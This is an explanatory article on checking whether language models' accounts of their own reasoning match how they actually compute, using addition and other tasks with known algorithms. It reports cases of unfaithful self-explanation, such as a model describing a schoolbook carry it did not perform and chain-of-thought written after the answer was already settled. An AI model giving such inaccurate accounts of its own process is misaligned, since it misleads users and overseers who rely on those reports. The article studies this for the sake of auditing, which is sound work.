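# Using tasks with known algorithms to audit model self-explanations

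## What the method compares, and what it needs

A self-explanation is a language model's statement of how or why it produced an output, such as the reply a chatbot gives when asked how it worked something out. Users read self-explanations to decide whether to rely on an answer, and developers read them to find faults. Both uses depend on the explanation being true, but normally nobody can check that, because there is no description of what the model actually did to compare it with.

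Auditing with known algorithms uses tasks simple enough that researchers can find out, or fix in advance, how a model does them, such as addition, sorting, looking up an entry in a table, or finding a path through a maze. Researchers ask the model how it does the task and compare its statement with the actual computation. The tasks matter little in themselves and are chosen because the model's explanations of them can be checked.

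Without a key, researchers have mostly tested explanations by changing a model's input and watching its output. One common test inserts a few words into a question. If the answer changes and the explanation never mentions the new words, the explanation fails. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely different results. They argue that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A model could pass even if one internal process produced the answer and an unrelated one produced the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests on the grounds that if changing an input shifts the output, the process must depend on that input. This is right, but an auditor who learns that the answer to a sum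 depends on both numbers still doesn't know how the model combined them.

### Three kinds of self-explanation

An *after-the-fact explanation* is one a model gives after it has already written its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to output. The explanation therefore comes from later passes, whose input includes the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees that these later passes use any of the internal activity that produced the answer. The model could construct a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

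A *chain of thought* consists of the steps a model writes before its final answer. These steps may help produce the answer, because every later pass takes them as input, but they may also have no effect on it. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024) describes two possibilities: the model solves the problem as it writes, or it has the answer by the time it has read the question and then writes the steps as an after-the-fact explanation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found signs of the second in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They could read the final answer from the models' internal activity far earlier than a monitor could tell it from the text, especially on easy questions.

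A *statement of a learned rule* describes a general habit, while the other two kinds describe a single answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose between products on behalf of invented characters. "Gregor Samsa", for example, chose between washing machines according to weights on five attributes, including noise and price. They showed the models only the choices, never the weights, and later asked the models to give the weights as numbers. A taxonomy in *Position* (2026) similarly separates explanations of why two nearly identical cases came out differently from explanations of what many cases have in common.

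### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing the two, since an explanation can have either quality without the other. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

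Asking whether users do better with explanations than without them doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that justifies its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

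In arithmetic, the most plausible explanation is the method taught at school, which a model has read about many times. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, they found no schoolbook carry, though the model described one. An auditor who checks explanations against the textbook method is therefore measuring plausibility. To measure faithfulness, the auditor must compare the explanation with what the model did, including its mistakes. For example, if a model answers 22 to 27 + 5 because it dropped the carry, and reports that it added the digits and dropped the carry, its explanation is faithful.

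A statement can also match the process by luck. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it learned the phrase in training and not because it inspected its own structure. The paper therefore requires that a description be accurate and also causally depend on the thing it describes. Atkinson and colleagues call this causal dependence grounding, and they reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. Comparing a statement with a known algorithm tests its accuracy directly, but testing grounding takes further experiments.

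Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest grading faithfulness by model, task and region of the input, instead of giving a simple verdict of faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. Tasks with known algorithms suit this kind of grading well because an auditor can mark an explanation step by step.

### Function and algorithm

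A *function* specifies the output for each input. An *algorithm* is a series of steps for computing that output, and one function can have many algorithms. For example, you can compute 27 + 5 by adding column by column and carrying the 1, or by counting up five from 27.

- Column addition starts with the units: 7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1. Then come the tens: 2 + 1 = 3. The answer is 32.
- Counting on starts at 27 and goes up five times: 28, 29, 30, 31, 32.
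- A memorised table has an entry for the pair 27 and 5, and the entry is 32. A table for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and using it involves no arithmetic at all.

Without slips, the three methods give the same answer for every pair in the table, so correct answers to those pairs don't show which method was used. But counting on takes longer for 27 + 9 than for 27 + 2, while table lookup takes the same time for both. For 27 + 5, forgetting the carry gives 22, and miscounting by one gives 31 or 33. Table lookup fails on any pair outside the table. Speed, errors and failures outside the table are therefore evidence about the method, but not proof. Someone who answers 33 may have miscounted, or may have used the column method and misremembered 7 + 5 as 13.

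Much work on faithfulness has assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The small sum is a counterexample to this assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg reported without endorsing.

So a model's statement can be right about the function while nobody knows whether it is right about the algorithm. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from the model's choices and compared them with the weights the model reported. A good match means the model described its function correctly. The network could compute a weighted sum in many ways, and the reported weights don't specify which one it used. A model's statement that it carried the one is a claim about steps, and only evidence about steps can settle it. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* raises this harder question with models trained to sort lists,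 do two-step lookups, and play chess and a small grid game in a single forward pass. The training specified what the models should output but not how they should compute it.

### Four sources of a known algorithm

The most direct source is *reverse engineering*, in which researchers work out what a trained network does. A network carries information as activity, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A *feature* is a pattern in this activity that responds to something recognisable, such as "the sum ends in 5". A *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a computation. Researchers can check whether a quantity such as the carried digit is present by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the quantity out of the activity. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the quantity. To test that, researchers need an *intervention*,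 in which they change or remove some of the activity and see whether the output changes.

Interventions can mislead too. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong option, and looked in their activity for a direction that encoded which option the hint had named. In the strongest case, he recovered the named option almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Changing the activity along that direction also had a larger effect than changing it along a random direction of matching geometry, which would ordinarily count as good evidence. But when he scrambled the labels and fitted a direction the same way, the resulting meaningless direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

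Researchers can also *train a chosen rule into a model*, as Atkinson and colleagues did with their invented characters. Or they can *build a network to run a program*, using a compiler to translate a short program into the network's weights without training. The remaining source, a *formal verifier*, does not involve the model's internals. It is a program that checks each written step against the rules of a procedure. In a maze search, it might check whether the search rules allow the model's next square.

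| Source | What it costs | What it assures |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering a trained network | Access to the internals and much specialist labour | Steps the network takes, on the prompts studied and as far as the interventions reach |
| Training a chosen rule into a model | A training run, and a model that differs from the one people use | The function, once the model's outputs fit the rule |
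| Building a network to run a program | Writing the program, for a network that usually does nothing else | The steps, by construction |
| Checking written steps with a verifier | A task with a formal procedure, and a checker for it | That the text follows the rules, whether or not the answer came from the text |

The more certain researchers are of a network's algorithm, the less the network tends to resemble the models whose explanations people want to check. A network that only runs a sorting program cannot produce language, so it has no self-explanation to audit. It is useful mainly for testing reverse-engineering tools, because researchers already know what the tools should find. Researchers can reverse-engineer ordinary models, but the resulting account is partial, and other accounts may also fit.

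### The minimum for a sound comparison

The audit requires evidence of the method the model actually used, a statement from the model obtained without giving that method away, an estimate of how often the model would be right by guessing, and an outside observer.

A question such as "did you carry the one?" reveals the method to the model. The model's own earlier output also reveals it if the model can read that output, because it could infer its rule from a list of its past choices, as any reader could. For this reason, Atkinson and colleagues put every choice and every request for weights in a separate conversation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model to explain itself may change how it decides, in which case the auditor is no longer studying the process of interest.

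The *guess rate* is how often a model would state the right method without having learned or used it. If a network happened to add by carrying, a model could score full marks by repeating the textbook. Atkinson and colleagues drew their characters' weights at random so that common sense about washing machines would not help. Even so, before any training on the characters, every Qwen3 model they tried except the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, described its own choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that the same common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. A model can therefore score above zero on such a test without having learned anything about the rule.

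An *outside observer* is another model or a person who explains or predicts the same behaviour without access to the first model's internals. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison with people in 1977. If the observer does as well as the model, the model's statement need not rest on special knowledge of itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model will predict itself better than it predicts a very different model just because it resembles itself. The fair comparison is therefore with a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, asking whether a model's answers about language matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched those of similar models. After accounting for similarity,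 they found no evidence of a better match.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a looser comparison. They gave a second model one of the first model's answers, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and asked it to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. The second model made its prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

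(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80 to 85 percent, for example, scores 0.25. Across 18 models, self-explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge. By Song and colleagues' reasoning, some of the advantage could come from similarity alone, since a different model may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

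What the observer is allowed to see also matters. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) illustrates this with hidden preference weights. A model that reports these weights seems to have private knowledge if the observer sees only one conversation and so cannot know them. But an observer who can sample many of the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how experimenters measure them.

### A precedent with schoolchildren

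Psychologists compared stated methods with actual ones in children well before anyone did so with language models. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, used sums of the form a + b − b, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and then subtract, or notice that the last two numbers cancel and answer 18. The shortcut is much faster, so the solution time is evidence of the method that does not depend on what the child says. Immediately after each problem, the experimenters asked the child how they had solved it.

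Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes the experiment, which began with 39 German second graders. The experimenters set aside the eight who already used the shortcut in the first session, divided the other 31 at random into two groups and saw them once a week for eight weeks in all. In four of the sessions, one group got 20 problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other got ten of these and ten of the form a + b − c, where the shortcut does not help. A trial counted as use of the shortcut if the child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that he or she had not added or subtracted. If the child met the first two conditions but claimed to have calculated, the trial counted as an unconscious shortcut.

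Almost 90 percent of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported it. The average time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three trials before a child's first unconscious shortcut to under 3 seconds on the shortcut itself. In the group that got only shortcut problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously on 80 percent of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9 percent of trials in the whole experiment. Within five trials of first using the shortcut, 80 percent of the children in that group reported it. *Unconscious Insights* concludes that the children had not lacked the words to describe it.

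*Investigating the role of attention in the identification of associativity shortcuts* (Eaves, Gilmore and Attridge, 2020) cautions that a fast answer suggests which method a person used but does not prove it, and that verbal reports depend on people noticing, remembering and accurately describing what they did. The timing evidence is strong in this case, because children do not become four times faster at arithmetic from one problem to the next. The reports are easier to doubt, and a child at school may say "I added and then subtracted" because that sounds like the proper way to do a sum.

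Siegler and Roberto Araya later simulated the children with a computer program whose algorithm was known exactly. The program could report a strategy only when the number of uses multiplied by the average time per use passed a threshold. A new, fast strategy scores low on both, so the program usually didn't report the shortcut at first. It found the shortcut in all 50 runs, and in 81 percent of them it used the shortcut before it could report it. The simulation also changed how Siegler interpreted the original data. He and Stern had counted five strategies in the children's behaviour, but the program produced all five patterns with only two, calculation and the shortcut. The other patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation at an earlier or later point, or when the program used the shortcut before it could report it. This shows that researchers can infer more strategies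 from behaviour than are in use, though it doesn't prove that children work this way.

A language model that answers in a single forward pass runs through the same layers for 18 + 5 − 5 as for 18 + 5 − 3, and takes just as long. Researchers therefore can't use timing to learn how it adds, and have to look at its internal activity instead.

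## How language models add: the recovered algorithms

Addition is one of the tasks that researchers have reverse-engineered most thoroughly, so an auditor who asks a model how it added two numbers can compare the reply with several published accounts of what happens inside the network. These accounts are nearly complete for small networks trained only on arithmetic. For models that learned to add while learning to predict text, the accounts are partial and seem at first to disagree.

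### Modular addition by rotation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and the clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 5 + 9 = 2 mod 12, where 2 is the remainder after dividing 14 by 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the method that small transformers learn for modular addition, which treats numbers as angles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to other operations, reports that their network had a single layer and added modulo 113.

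1. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). The step size *w* is a whole multiple of 360°/*p*, where *p* is the modulus, so counting from 0 up to *p* brings the point back to its start.
2. It combines the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a* + *b*. Multiplying and adding coordinates is enough, because of two identities from school trigonometry:

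   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. It gives every candidate answer *c* a score, which it can build from the two results above:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when *c* equals *a* + *b* mod *p*. The paper's companion website, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes the last step as rotating the combined point back by *c*.

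For 5 + 9 mod 12, take a step of 30°. The number 5 sits at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The number 9 sits at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The identities give

cos = (−0.866 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.866 × −1) = 0.866

which is the point at 60°, the place of the number 2. Candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866 each, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The two angles add up to 420°, but the network never has to subtract 360°, because 420° and 60° are the same point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a line, 14 and 2 are different places.

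With a modulus of 113 and the smallest possible step, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by adding up the scores from several step sizes. At a step 40 times as large, for example, the neighbours score only −0.61. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the network's weights and activity, and by removing chosen frequencies (each step size is a frequency) to see how the answers changed.

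During training, the network can hold two methods at once. It first memorises the sums it has seen, then develops the rotation circuit alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumps only when the memorised answers fade, a delayed improvement known as grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that memorisation and rotation are the only two kinds of circuit that matter for performance on this task. Partway through training, then, the explanations "I remembered it" and "I worked it out" would both be partly true. Other one-layer networks learn a different algorithm for the same sums.

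Researchers can miss an algorithm because of how they describe the network's activity. In networks trained on modular multiplication, earlier analyses found activity spread over every frequency, which suggested a messier method, but the spread came from how they labelled the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabelled each number by its logarithm and found rotation there too. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. Multiplying the numbers becomes adding their exponents, which the network can do by rotating.

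### Rotation in pretrained models

A network trained on only one kind of sum differs greatly from a model that learned arithmetic from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for rotation in three open models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia 77.2 percent.

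In all three models, the activity for numbers formed a generalised helix. As the number grows, the activity moves along a line while going round four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so the position on it gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this shape by *patching*, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers might store the model's activity at the first number in 27 + 5, then insert it at the first number in 63 + 5. If the model now favours 32, the stored activity carried the information that the number was 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark also inserted a reconstruction from the helix formula in place of the real activity. At the most effective layer, the real activity raised the score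 of the right answer by 8.34, the helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

They then traced which parts of GPT-J carry out each step. In a transformer, *attention heads* copy information from one token to another, and *neurons* combine the information at each token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of both numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into the helix of the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. When they kept 1 percent of the neurons and set the rest to their average activity, the model still completed 80 percent of its prompts. Replacing the inputs of the neurons they kept with fitted wave formulas preserved about three quarters of this performance.

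Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, but they did not show how. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that computation and say that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it either. They also allow that rotation may be one of several methods used at once. The helix of the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at adding, than in the other two.

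Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) have since examined Llama 3.1 8B more closely in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, beginning with calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, the model takes August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve, where it could reach the answer by rotating August halfway round.

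The evidence again comes from patching. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered with a number such as 14, and the probability of a month never rose. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after patching they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped 15 around to 3. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. In the other direction, copying activity from 6 + 8 into an unrelated month question made the model answer "February". Patches in this direction worked at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

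The same method showed where some mistakes arise. When Llama answered month questions wrongly, such as twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63 percent of interventions. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. If it blamed such an error on miscounting, its explanation would sound plausible but be false.

Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent when Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons, but only to 86 percent when they switched off all the layer's other neurons instead. Most of the additional errors in the second case were on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods.

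Each of these neurons works with one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates the division of labour with 6 + 8:

- With period 2, the remainders are 0 + 0 = 0.
- With period 5, they are 1 + 3 = 4.
- With period 10, they are 6 + 8 = 14, which wraps to 4.

The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all fit these remainders, and the circles with longer periods determine which is right.

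Feucht and colleagues also came closer to finding the missing step. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the incoming activity. On calendar questions, one reading depends on the first number and the other on the second in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind. However, the researchers did not show that the neurons implement the identities, and on ordinary sums each reading depends on both numbers.

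Feucht and colleagues could steer the model to a chosen answer by rotating the circles, but only after enlarging them tenfold. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote to its own account. Feucht and colleagues also did not study how the model gets from 14 to February.

### Pattern neurons and digit circuits

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B before Kantamneni and Tegmark did, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, and reached a very different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that the models have no single method for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each favour some answers over others.

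Researchers first used patching to find the circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. When they set every component outside the circuit to its average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. (This figure is called the circuit's "faithfulness", but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful.) In each of the 16 layers where the model forms the answer, 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

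Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active. On 226 − 68, for example, one active neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. Several neurons can determine the answer together. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of even numbers, and a third raises those of numbers that leave remainder 3 after division by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by all three, and one more range neuron can pick out 158.

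The researchers could assign 91 percent of the top neurons to such a pattern. Their criterion was loose, because a neuron counted if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with those the pattern predicted. They also chose the patterns themselves and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a network.

The interventions give firmer support. Removing the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from a baseline of 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Neurons with other patterns still boosted the right answer, which kept accuracy from collapsing. Removing neurons for several patterns that fit the same problem did much more harm. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Llama had no shortage of relevant neurons when it answered wrongly, but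 on average they boosted the right answer slightly less.

The same neurons work on more than bare sums. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama models the same calculations as sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons shared across all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. The result shows that the answer passes through these neurons, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it, because the successful run had already solved the same problem and the copied activity may have carried the answer across.

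Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order than a bag of rules suggests. ("Modular" here means built from separate parts, not clock arithmetic.) They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position, and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. To test a group, they copied its activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the units group's activity from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573.

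In Llama 3 8B, the top answer changed to the predicted one in 51 percent of additions for the units group, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. Where the intervention had an effect, it mostly affected the intended digit, but in many cases the answer did not change.

Baeumel and colleagues had left carries out of these sums, so they tested carries separately. They copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. This should change the answer from 578 to 582 if the group also handles the carry, or to 572 if it handles only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which suggests that some other part of the model handles carries.

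Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to look for carries in Llama 3 8B Instruct. By layer 19, the probes could detect almost perfectly whether each column had produced a carry. By about the same layer, they could also decode the whole sum. Yan did not intervene on the probed activations, so the study does not show whether the model uses the carries to reach the sum. The probes may have detected a by-product, since the two numbers and their sum determine where the carries were.

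### Networks that learn to carry

Small transformers trained on ordinary addition learn to carry. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer network that added five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The network worked on each column separately. One attention head handled the sum of the column's two digits, while two others checked the next two columns to the right for a carry. From this, they predicted that the network would fail when a carry had to travel further. Predicting an unknown failure tests a description of a method better than fitting known successes does, and this prediction was correct. The network could add 45 and 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555.

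A second layer removes the weakness, as Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, found. The difficulty is that a language model writes from left to right, while carries travel from right to left, so the first digit it writes may depend on the last column. The network's solution starts by sorting the columns into three types:

- A column that sums to 10 or more produces a carry.
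- A column that sums to 8 or less does not.
- A column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one.

The network then determines whether each column that sums to 9 produces a carry, starting from the right. In 44444 + 55556, the units sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9. The units carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, and so on to the left, so the first digit of the answer, 100000, is 1. By the time the network has computed this digit, it has also determined which of the remaining columns receive a carry. It then adds each column, including any carry.

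Quirke and colleagues identified the steps by replacing the output of one part of the network at a time with its average and noting which digits went wrong. They discarded two earlier hypotheses about the algorithm before finding this one. The five-digit network used only 36 parts to add, each an attention head or a block of neurons at one token position. All fifteen two-layer networks they trained, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, followed the same algorithm. Most got more than 99.999 percent of sums right, helped by training data with extra examples of rare carries.

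"I added the digits and carried the one" would be a fair description of how these networks add, although, unlike schoolchildren, they compute all the carries before they output anything. The networks cannot give this or any other description because their vocabulary consists of digits and arithmetic signs.

Pretrained models differ partly because they divide numbers into tokens differently. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it never receives the digits of 347 separately and must produce a three-digit answer in one forward pass. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that just before Gemma wrote the first digit of an answer, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller and short-lived group for the tens, and none for the units. They suggest that Gemma works out only the digit it is about to write and checks the next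 column for a possible carry.

### One mechanism or several

| Account | Models | Share of behaviour | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of helices (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J in detail; also Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1% of neurons complete 80% of prompts | How two helices become one |
| Shared adding module (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 neurons, alone in their layer, keep accuracy at 86% instead of 95% | How the sum becomes a month or weekday |
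| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | The circuit keeps 96% of the correct answer's score | Neurons with no recognisable pattern |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B; also Gemma 2 9B | Swaps change the chosen digit as predicted in 15 to 68.5% of additions | Carries, and how the digits are put together |
| Carrying (Quirke and colleagues) | Fifteen small two-layer networks | Same algorithm in all fifteen | Whether larger models do anything similar |

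The percentages are not comparable, because some measure how well a model adds with most of its parts disabled, while the figures for digit circuits measure how often a swap produces a predicted answer. A circuit can also keep 96 percent of a model's performance without anyone understanding how it works, because the figure shows only that the circuit contains the right parts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm and Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is one, but much of this disagreement disappears when we look at what the neurons respond to. A neuron that responds to even results has a period of 2, and one that responds to results with remainder 4 after division by 5 has a period of 5. A neuron that responds to a range of results gives the rough size of the answer, as does a position on the line or on a wide circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features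 but consider them only part of the mechanism. Naganna and colleagues found neurons that are shared across formats, and the most common types for addition responded to digit patterns, remainders and ranges of the result. We would also expect these types in a model that adds by rotation.

The best evidence for a connection between the two descriptions comes from the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They look like simple pattern detectors when plotted one at a time, but those with the same period give the correct angle for the sum when added together. So the same neurons fit both descriptions, at least in this layer. Baeumel and colleagues suggest something similar about digits. In a small, informal check, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in their hundreds group and one for even results in their units group.

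This combined picture explains how a model could add without carrying. For 27 + 5, the circle with period 10 gives a last digit of 2. The circle with period 100 puts the answer somewhere around 32, but neighbouring numbers lie so close together on it that the model could not reliably distinguish 32 from 31 or 33 using that circle alone. Since 32 is the only nearby number that ends in 2, the tens digit comes out right without a carry from the units. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, Llama's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, which is consistent with this picture. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59, one for the approximate size and one for the last digit, also fit it.

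Other differences are harder to reconcile. The digit groups in Llama 3 8B together include about 60 percent of the neurons in an average layer, while 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B contributes to addition. The selection methods probably explain part of this gap. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activity varies with the digits, but such neurons don't necessarily affect the answer. Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that write into the part of the activity that carries the sum. The accounts also differ on whether addition happens in a single layer, in five layers or across the upper half of the model, and nobody has yet tested all of them on the same model with the same sums.

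None of these studies would support an explanation in which Llama adds 27 and 5 by writing down 2 and carrying 1. An explanation in which it works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately would be much closer to their findings. Whether the explanation should also mention circles depends on how much detail the auditor expects.

### Mistakes in long sums

Interventions require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, so their main evidence is the mistakes these models make. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most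 made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits.

Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a *misalignment*, the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting 555555 one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, a match that would occur by chance about once in 50,000 answers. In a *close carry error*, the model carries from a column that sums to 9, or fails to carry from one that sums to 10.

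| Developer | Model | Mistakes of these two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the figures don't indicate how often current models make mistakes. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with code usually wrote a short program to add the numbers, and made mistakes only when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

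The misalignments reflect how the models split numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 also uses three-digit tokens, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over.

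Errors at close carries looked much like independent events. If a model has the same chance *p* of failing at each close carry, it gets all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2 percent chance of failure and 15 close carries, the probability is 74 percent. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, and the formula often matched the observed positions of the first error, most closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry.

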